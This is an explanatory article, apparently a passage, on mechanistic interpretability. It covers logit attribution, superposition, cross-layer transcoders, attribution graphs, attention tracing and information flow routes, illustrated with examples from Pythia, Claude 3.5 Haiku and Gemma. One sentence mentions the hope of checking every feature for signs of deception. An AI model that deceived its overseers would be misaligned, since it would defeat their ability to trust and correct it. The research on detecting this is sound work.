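# Explaining Every Prediction of a Language Model: Mechanistic Interpretation Token by Token

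## What happens when a model predicts one token, and what would count as explaining it?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers take a trained network, in recent years usually a language model, and try to reconstruct the procedure it follows, much as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. They have to reconstruct the procedure because nobody wrote it. Developers design a training process, which sets the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does.

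A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Each token takes one run of the network, called a forward pass, so a 500-token reply takes about 500 forward passes. Some interpretability researchers hope eventually to explain every pass by identifying which parts of the model raised the chosen token's score, by how much, and what in the text those parts responded to. Others doubt that this is possible, or that people need it before they rely on a model.

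### The forward pass

The right next token for the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" is "Italy". *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) used prompts of this form to study how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, recalls facts.

Before the network runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary, often around 50,000 of them. Tokens do not always match words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is a single token when a space precedes it and otherwise splits into "R" and "alph". The network then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. The vector is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at that token's position that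 every later layer adds to.

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, consists of many layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with an attention block followed by an MLP block. The attention block contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position *i* as

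$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $a_{ij}$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that stays fixed after training. The head computes the weights, which add up to 1, by comparing position *i* with itself and every earlier position. The weights determine which positions the head takes information from, and the matrix determines what it passes on. At the last token of the example, "of", one head may draw almost entirely on "Colosseum" and another on "country".

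An MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. The block then adds each neuron's fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by another table, the unembedding matrix, to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. A sampling step outside the network then picks either the most probable token or a random one according to the probabilities,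 and appends it to the text for the next pass.

### The logits as a sum

Every block changes the residual stream only by adding to it. The final vector is therefore the sum of everything that the components added at that position, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then summing. In the form that Ferrando and colleagues use,

$$\text{logits} = x_n W_U + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \text{Attn}^{l,h}_n W_U + \sum_{l} \text{MLP}^{l}_n W_U$$

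where $x_n$ is the embedding of the last token, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, *l* runs over layers and *h* over the heads in a layer. For any one candidate, such as "Italy", this gives a list of numbers, one per component, that add up to the candidate's logit. The equation leaves out the final rescaling, whose size depends on all the parts together. The sum is exact only after the researcher has frozen that factor at the value it took on this prompt.

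Direct logit attribution is the practice of reading off these numbers. It grew out of the logit lens, a 2020 method that applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network to see which tokens already score highly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such readings may be noisy in early layers.

Chughtai and colleagues used the sum to analyze factual recall and found that no single component was responsible for the answer. Some heads drew on the subject of the prompt and raised tokens associated with the Colosseum, including "Italy". Others drew on "country of" and raised the names of many countries, regardless of the subject. A mixed group did both, and the MLP blocks at the last position raised countries in general. The model predicted "Italy" because all of these contributions raised it. The heads that draw on the subject act even when their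 contribution is irrelevant. For example, one raised "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The researchers compare this mechanism to a test for divisibility by six in which one part adds 1 for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of three, and a constant subtracts 1.5, so that only numbers meeting both conditions end above zero.

Without this additive structure, there would be no obvious way to divide up the credit for a prediction, and tracing one would be nearly impossible. But a list of contributions doesn't fully explain the prediction. Each component computes its output from a residual stream that all the earlier layers have already altered, and the sum doesn't show why a head drew on "Colosseum" or how the link to Italy became available there. The sum also leaves out some of the decisive work. Earlier research that Chughtai and colleagues build on found that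 early MLP blocks look up facts about a subject at the subject's last token, whereas every term in the sum belongs to the final position of the prompt.

Individual terms can also mislead. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) examined a four-layer model in which six heads cancel most of what one first-layer head adds to the stream. On average, the cancelling heads removed about 61% of that head's apparent contribution to the gap between the two leading tokens. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top", and just as strongly when the experimenters replaced its input with unrelated text. This was one head in one very small model, and Janiak and colleagues leave open how common such cancellation is elsewhere.

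In larger models, the direct contributions do carry information. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for the heads that let a model answer from a passage whose wording differs from the answer. They ranked heads by how much each added to the answer's logit from the relevant passage. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered its score from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads from the strongest rival ranking, which scores heads by their attention to a token that the model then copies, lowered it only to 0.292. But when the researchers directly measured each head's causal effect, only two of their ranking's top ten heads were also in the top ten by that measure. The ranking therefore identified heads that matter as a group, but did not show what each one does.

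### Features, circuits and superposition

An address such as "layer 22, head 17" explains nothing until someone finds out what that head does. In Pythia-2.8b, it raises "basketball" and no other sport. The search for parts with a recognisable meaning began with image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In *Zoom In* (2020), they proposed two units of explanation that the field still uses.

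A feature is a unit of internal activity that stands for one recognisable property of the input. In InceptionV1, a feature might stand for a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives examples for language models, such as "this text is Python code" or a token being the last one in "Eiffel Tower". A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which some of them produce others. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects a car by combining wheels at the bottom of a region with windows at the top. Nanda concedes that both terms are fuzzy, and no definition of "feature" is generally accepted.

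Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A researcher therefore can't label every neuron with a single feature and read the circuits from those labels. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the connection stands for 25 possible relations, which the researcher cannot examine one by one.

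The same difficulty limited the first work on transformers. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, reverse-engineered models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They left out MLP blocks because they had made little progress in finding neurons with a clear meaning. In the two-layer models they discovered induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. Induction heads worked even on random strings of tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

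A possible reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Olah and colleagues had already seen something similar in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) then produced the effect deliberately by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them afterwards. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but stored more than two, with some interference between them, when each was rarely active.

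Polysemantic neurons are evidence for superposition but do not prove it. A layer with exactly as many features as neurons could still represent those features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, so that each neuron responded to several. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces observations of such neurons to 2013 and cites a study of a small language model whose neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. In 2026 researchers still disputed how far superposition describes real language models. The hypothesis has nevertheless shaped research since 2023, when researchers began training auxiliary networks to separate the presumed features. They later linked these features into attribution graphs, which show what contributed to a single prediction.

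### Highlighted words and the model's own reasons

Input attribution is an older way of explaining a prediction that takes less computation. It marks the words of the prompt that mattered most, either by calculating how sensitive the output is to each token's vector or by deleting a token and recording how the probability changes. For the Colosseum prompt, a good method would presumably mark "Colosseum" and "country". That result fits the additive mechanism and an earlier proposal, in which the model retrieves only the correct fact about the subject, equally well. A mechanistic explanation has to show which one the model uses.

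Ferrando and colleagues report that popular highlighting methods contradict one another and that some give nearly the same results when the model itself changes. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an improved version on real mistakes by small models. They compared the model's first wrong token with an alternative that would have corrected the answer, and traced the difference in logits back to the prompt and the model's internal states. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, had such a clean pair of tokens. Among these, the method was informative in some cases and unhelpful in others.

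One could also ask the model why it wrote "Italy", and it might answer that the Colosseum is in Rome and Rome is in Italy. Those facts are correct, but the answer consists of new tokens from later forward passes, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that they describe the earlier pass. The mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found does not contain this two-step chain. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is different because later passes take that text as input, so it can affect what they produce. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, classify reading such text as an explanation of the whole system, including the sampling step and the accumulated text. This kind of explanation leaves open why any single pass gave the probabilities it did.

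They also distinguish two standards of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The schoolbook rule for addition could be behaviourally faithful to a model that adds correctly by a different method. Mechanistic interpretability aims for the stricter standard, and researchers can test such an explanation, and possibly refute it, by intervening on the parts of the model it describes.

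### One prediction, a body of text, or every input

Explaining a model's predictions can mean very different amounts of work. The smallest task is to explain one chosen prediction, which the literature calls a local explanation. Even then, somebody has to decide what about that prediction needs explaining. Chughtai and colleagues point to a well-known study of sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The study explained why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it expects a name at all.

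A more demanding aim is to explain every prediction on some body of text, which rules out picking convenient examples. Predicting a comma or half a word then counts as much as predicting "Italy". The result would still hold only for text of that kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, and an explanation that holds for news articles may not hold for computer code or for a prompt designed to provoke unusual behaviour.

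A global explanation covers what the model would do on any input. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace the field to asking how a model solves a general class of problems, rather than why it made one decision. In their view, researchers understand a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Nanda describes a more ambitious hope, "enumerative safety", in which people would understand every feature in a model and could check them all for signs of deception.

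In 2021, Elhage and colleagues came close to a global explanation of the simplest case, a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP blocks. They rewrote each head as tables that show which earlier token, combined with which current token, makes which next token more likely. The tables also revealed errors that the design makes unavoidable. For example, a head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must do the same for "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". But a single table of a head's effects on the output has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to that of someone who knows how to query a large database, because the algorithm is no longer mysterious but contains far too much for a person to hold in mind.

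## How is a single prediction traced through the model?

Almost none of the 2.5 billion entries in that table matter for any one prompt. Tracing a prediction means finding the parts of the model that did matter and working out how they affected one another to produce the output. Much of the recent work uses circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

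The first worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model must build the acronym from the words in the prompt. The tokenizer marks capitals with a separate symbol and treats "dag" as a single token, so the model must pick out three initials and order them correctly in one forward pass.

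The researchers trace such a prediction by training a substitute for the MLP blocks and correcting it until it reproduces the model exactly on the chosen prompt. They then compute how much each part contributed to every later part, discard the weak contributions, label what is left, and test the result by changing activity inside the original model.

### A substitute for the MLP blocks

Neurons are poor units for tracing a prediction because many are polysemantic and because their nonlinear function makes it hard to divide a neuron's output among its inputs. A transcoder avoids both problems. It is an auxiliary network that takes the same input as an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output, using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active on any token. A related tool, the sparse autoencoder, represents the activity at one point in the network as a sum of features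 but does not show how a block turned its input into its output.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block at that layer and at every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

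The encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ holds one vector per feature, which determines what pattern in the residual stream the feature responds to. Multiplying it by the residual stream gives the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU leaves this value unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder matrices $W_{dec}$ then reconstruct the output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

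$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2 \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the true output of the MLP block, $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is the combined output vector of feature *i*. The researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. The reconstruction loss, $L_{MSE}$, penalises inaccurate imitation, while the sparsity loss penalises active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature is penalised little more than a moderately active one, so the penalty mostly limits how many features are active. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features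 to interpret but usually makes the imitation less accurate.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active.

The cross-layer design makes the graphs simpler. Models often amplify the same information over many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer gives every repetition its own feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features in the first layer. Overall, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. But if the original model passes through a series of Copenhagen and Denmark steps that reinforce one another, the shorter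 graph leaves them out.

### An exact match on one prompt

Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which on its own is a rough copy of the original. The best one for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

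To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention weights of every head, the factors that rescale the residual stream, and the gap between each MLP block's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. The local replacement model reuses the attention weights and rescaling factors as constants and adds each gap back as a fixed correction. Its activations and logits then exactly match those of the original.

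The correction would produce this match even with a useless transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones. It also holds only as long as nothing changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

The main benefit of holding the attention weights and rescaling factors constant is linearity. The only nonlinear step is then each feature's threshold, and everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used this property, noting that attention outputs and transcoders form an exactly linear graph for a given input. Ameisen and colleagues took the core of their procedure from another 2024 paper, by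 Dunefsky and colleagues, and added cross-layer features, error corrections and a different way of pruning.

### Contributions from one feature to another

The attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model contributed to one another. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error corrections and the most likely next tokens. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source version of the method, includes either the ten most likely tokens or as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer. Inactive features do not appear, even if the prediction depended on something suppressing them. The error corrections have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method cannot account for what produced the errors.

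The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two, meaning the amount by which one unit of activation in the source changes the target's pre-activation. It is "virtual" because no such number exists among the model's parameters. The software computes it as

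$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The decoder vector on the left is what the source adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and the encoder vector on the right is what the target responds to. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ between them describes how the frozen network carries a signal from the source's position to the target's, summed over every possible route. At each layer, a signal can stay in the residual stream unchanged or pass through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's recorded attention weight and output matrix. A feature on the word "Digital" can affect a feature at the end of the prompt only through at least one attention head.

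Because all of this is linear, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a feature that promotes words beginning with "DA" has a threshold of 1.5 and receives five inputs.

| Source (invented example) | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" feature | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Analytics" feature | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "Group" feature | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
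| Token "(" | – | – | 0.3 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.7 |
| **Pre-activation of the "DA" feature** | | | **4.0** |

The total of 4.0 exceeds the threshold, so the feature is active with a value of 4.0. If its virtual weight to the "DAG" logit is 0.5, it adds 2.0 to that logit. Without the "Digital" and "Analytics" features, the pre-activation would be 0.2 and the feature would add nothing. The total includes 0.7 from the error node, which nobody can trace further back.

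One backward pass from a target gives the contribution of every earlier node to it. The computing time therefore grows with the number of active features. Researchers often start from the output and work backwards through the most influential features first.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes that had the most influence on the output, whether directly or through other nodes. The procedure takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. These shares form a matrix $A$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the total influence of one node on another is the sum over paths of every length:

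$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the invented example, the absolute values add up to 5.6, of which "Digital" contributes 36% and "Analytics" 32%. If the "DAG" logit gets 80% of its input from the "DA" feature and 20% directly from "Digital", the influence of "Digital" on the logit is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36, or about 0.49, and the influence of "Analytics" is 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.26. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that lowered the score ranks as high as one that raised it by the same amount.

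By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. They chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. They show the effect of other thresholds on a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA". The completeness score in the table measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts the graph accounts for.

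| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises the score by 0.12. Raising it by another 0.17 takes 181 more nodes, so a reader who wants the remaining detail has to examine many nodes that each contribute little.

### Labels and groups

The features in a pruned graph are still only numbered, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, while those in late layers often promote a particular word. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but found human-written labels more reliable.

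They also combined features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prediction, and all three features contribute to the same later features. The grouping depends on the researcher's judgement of what matters in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods, but none covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work.

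The grouped graph for "DAG" has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter in the correct position in "DAG". These letter features contribute to features that promote "DAG" as a whole, and to the "DAG" logit. Features that respond to being inside an acronym and to the N already in the prompt also raise the logit. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph does not cover.

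The same procedure gives another view of factual recall. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. One path in its graph runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, including football. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan to basketball features, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". This resembles the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8b, but the graph also shows intermediate steps that a list of direct contributions to the logits leaves out.

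### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may work differently. To check, researchers change a feature's activation and fix the original model's MLP outputs at the resulting values over a range of layers, so that only later layers can react. They then run the remaining layers as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call this constrained patching.

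For the acronym, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by multiplying its activations by −1. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA" at the start of the acronym. These results matched the graph. Suppressing the feature that promotes A as the second letter barely changed the output, although it has a role in the graph. Multiplying its activation by −5 did have an effect. The researchers note that this feature is the only one in its group, while the corresponding group for D has six, and that it affects the output only indirectly.

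In the Michael Jordan example, suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features strongly reduced the "basketball" logit but had less effect on the other group, as expected if the two groups lie on parallel paths.

The tests are fairly lenient. For each group, the researchers chose the range of layers in which the intervention had the largest effect on the output. They also kept the attention weights frozen, so a direct link between two features is almost certain to pass, because the graph and the intervention use the same fixed weights. The tests are mainly informative about whether the effect carries over to later features and then to the output, as the graph predicts. Setting a feature to zero often changes too little to alter the prediction, so the researchers reverse activations instead. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

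Other researchers can repeat such tests on open models. Anthropic released the code in May 2025, and Hanna and colleagues used it to study how Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and added California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, at ten times their usual strength. The model's top answer changed from "Austin" (probability 0.44) to "Sacramento" (0.30).

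Tracing a prediction takes little computing time once a transcoder exists. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that it takes a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion, when the software traces back from at most 7,500 features. The package page for *circuit-tracer* lists transcoders for open models of up to 27 billion parameters, and people can get graphs for some smaller models on the website Neuronpedia without writing code. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images as input.

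### What frozen attention hides

An attribution graph traces the information that attention heads moved between positions, but it takes the attention weights as given. It therefore covers the OV circuit, which determines what a head reads and writes, but not the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. "Q" stands for the query from the current position, and "K" stands for the key from each earlier position.

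This omission does little harm for some predictions, but for others it removes the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases where it made their graphs "essentially useless". For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than to other words in the text, such as "visiting" or "sad".

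Researchers already had a good idea of the answer in this case, because the prediction looks like the work of an induction head. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes how such a head works in terms of features. An earlier head marks each token with a feature for the token before it, and the induction head compares the current token with these marks. When the current token is "Aunt", the induction head attends to a token marked "preceded by Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had already described this mechanism, so for this prompt the newer method gives less insight than the old one.

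The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question, in a case where nobody knew in advance how the model worked. Asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph for this prediction shows that information about the letter B moved from the second option to the answer. It leaves out how the model distinguished the correct option from the wrong ones, which is what someone asking about the prediction would want to know.

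### Tracing the attention weights

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover much of this gap. They started from the attention score, the number that a head computes for a pair of positions before the softmax function turns the scores into weights. In a standard head, the score is the product of the residual stream at the current position, a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$, and the residual stream at the earlier position. If one writes each residual stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

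$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j \left(f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature *i* at the current position, $b_j$ is the activation of feature *j* at the earlier position, and $f_i$ and $f_j$ are their directions in the residual stream. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

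This explains the attention of one head, but an edge in the original graphs can combine the effects of many heads. A signal that travels through several layers may pass through a different chain of heads on each route, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The attention part of an edge from a source feature to a target feature is then a sum over the heads in that layer:

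$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

In this formula, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are their positions. The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ determine what head *h* moves. Each head's term, called its head loading, measures its share of the edge. The researchers can use these loadings to identify the heads that matter, then examine why those heads attended where they did. In exchange, they gave up some of the exactness of the transcoder graphs, because edges that pass through an MLP block are no longer linear.

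For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" responded to two combinations of features. One led them to attend to names in general, and the other to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had moved information about "Aunt" onto the token "Sally". Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where they entered the attention scores of the relevant heads (about 3% to 10% of all heads). With strong enough suppression, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

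In the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the option with 1945. They attended to correct answers somewhat in any context, and more strongly when the context required choosing an option. When the researchers suppressed these features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed. This only partly fills in the step missing from the earlier graph, because Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model had computed that 1945 was correct. Error nodes obscured the inputs from the question.

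In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, important edges started from fairly general features on "banana", which did not make clear why the answers differed. The difference lay in which heads carried the edges. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted the noun, and another set when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that adds up the contributions of all heads would not show this difference.

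The repair is still incomplete. The softmax function makes a head's attention to one position depend on the scores of all the others, so a full explanation also has to cover why other positions scored lower. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects, and they did not settle how a token's position in the text affects attention. In February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues still wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field lacked tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. They divide the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few interpretable parts. Attention scores are high when the features at the two positions align within one of these parts.

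Another solution is to replace the attention blocks as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes a trained substitute called Lorsa, in which each head writes along a single direction and can therefore serve as a feature. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that combine Lorsa with transcoders. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced that Neuronpedia's users could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The graphs show each attention feature as a separate node and list the pairs of query and key features that led it to attend to a position.

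### A cheaper method: information flow routes

All of these methods depend on auxiliary networks trained for each model, but an earlier method, described in *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), does not. It works backwards from the final residual stream and identifies which incoming vectors mattered at each step. The nodes of its graph are the residual streams at each position and layer, and the edges are the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the direct connections between layers.

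The value at each node, $y$, is a sum of incoming vectors $z_1 + \dots + z_m$. The importance of one of them depends on how close it is to the total:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\right) \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

The expression $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, if the inputs are the single numbers 3, 2 and −1, which add up to 4, their proximities are 3, 2 and 0, and their importances are 60%, 40% and 0%. The algorithm keeps every edge whose importance is above a chosen threshold, often 1% to 4%, and repeats the step for the nodes at the other end of those edges until it reaches the model's input.

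Ferrando and Voita proposed information flow routes as an alternative to activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of the model's activity with activity from a contrasting prompt and reruns the model to see what changes. Patching needs a new run for every intervention. On a batch of 50 sentences of the "John and Mary" type, an automated patching method took 8 minutes, while information flow routes took 5 seconds. The routes largely recovered the attention heads that patching had found. They also included heads that matter for many kinds of text, such as those that attend to the previous token. Patching misses these heads when they behave the same way in both prompts.

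Patching results also depend on which contrasting prompt the researcher picks. One earlier study examined how GPT-2 completes a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. To isolate this ability, it used contrasting prompts whose first year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads stayed important in those prompts, presumably because the model still had to avoid "00". When they changed the ending to "00", the heads became less important.

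The method works on any prediction, so Ferrando and Voita could apply it to ordinary text instead of specially designed sentences. In Llama 2-7B, heads that attend to the previous token were among the most important in their layers. Some heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on general web text. At the first full stop in a text, most layers added almost nothing to the residual stream.

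The method gains speed by giving up detail. It counts an input that works against the total as unimportant, even if that input substantially lowered the result, as the −1 did in the example. It treats each MLP block as a single unit and, like the first attribution graphs, treats attention weights as constants. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, it could identify the heads that carried information from "Sally" to the end of the text, but not what that information was or why the heads attended to "Sally".

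## Should an explanation be written in neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights?

The size of an attribution graph depends on the units a researcher chooses. Suppose a tiny layer outputs (3, 4). Along the two axes, this output has two parts, 3 and 4. Along its own direction, it has one part, of length 5. Both descriptions are exact. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a poor choice of directions can turn a few dozen contributions into thousands that mean nothing individually.

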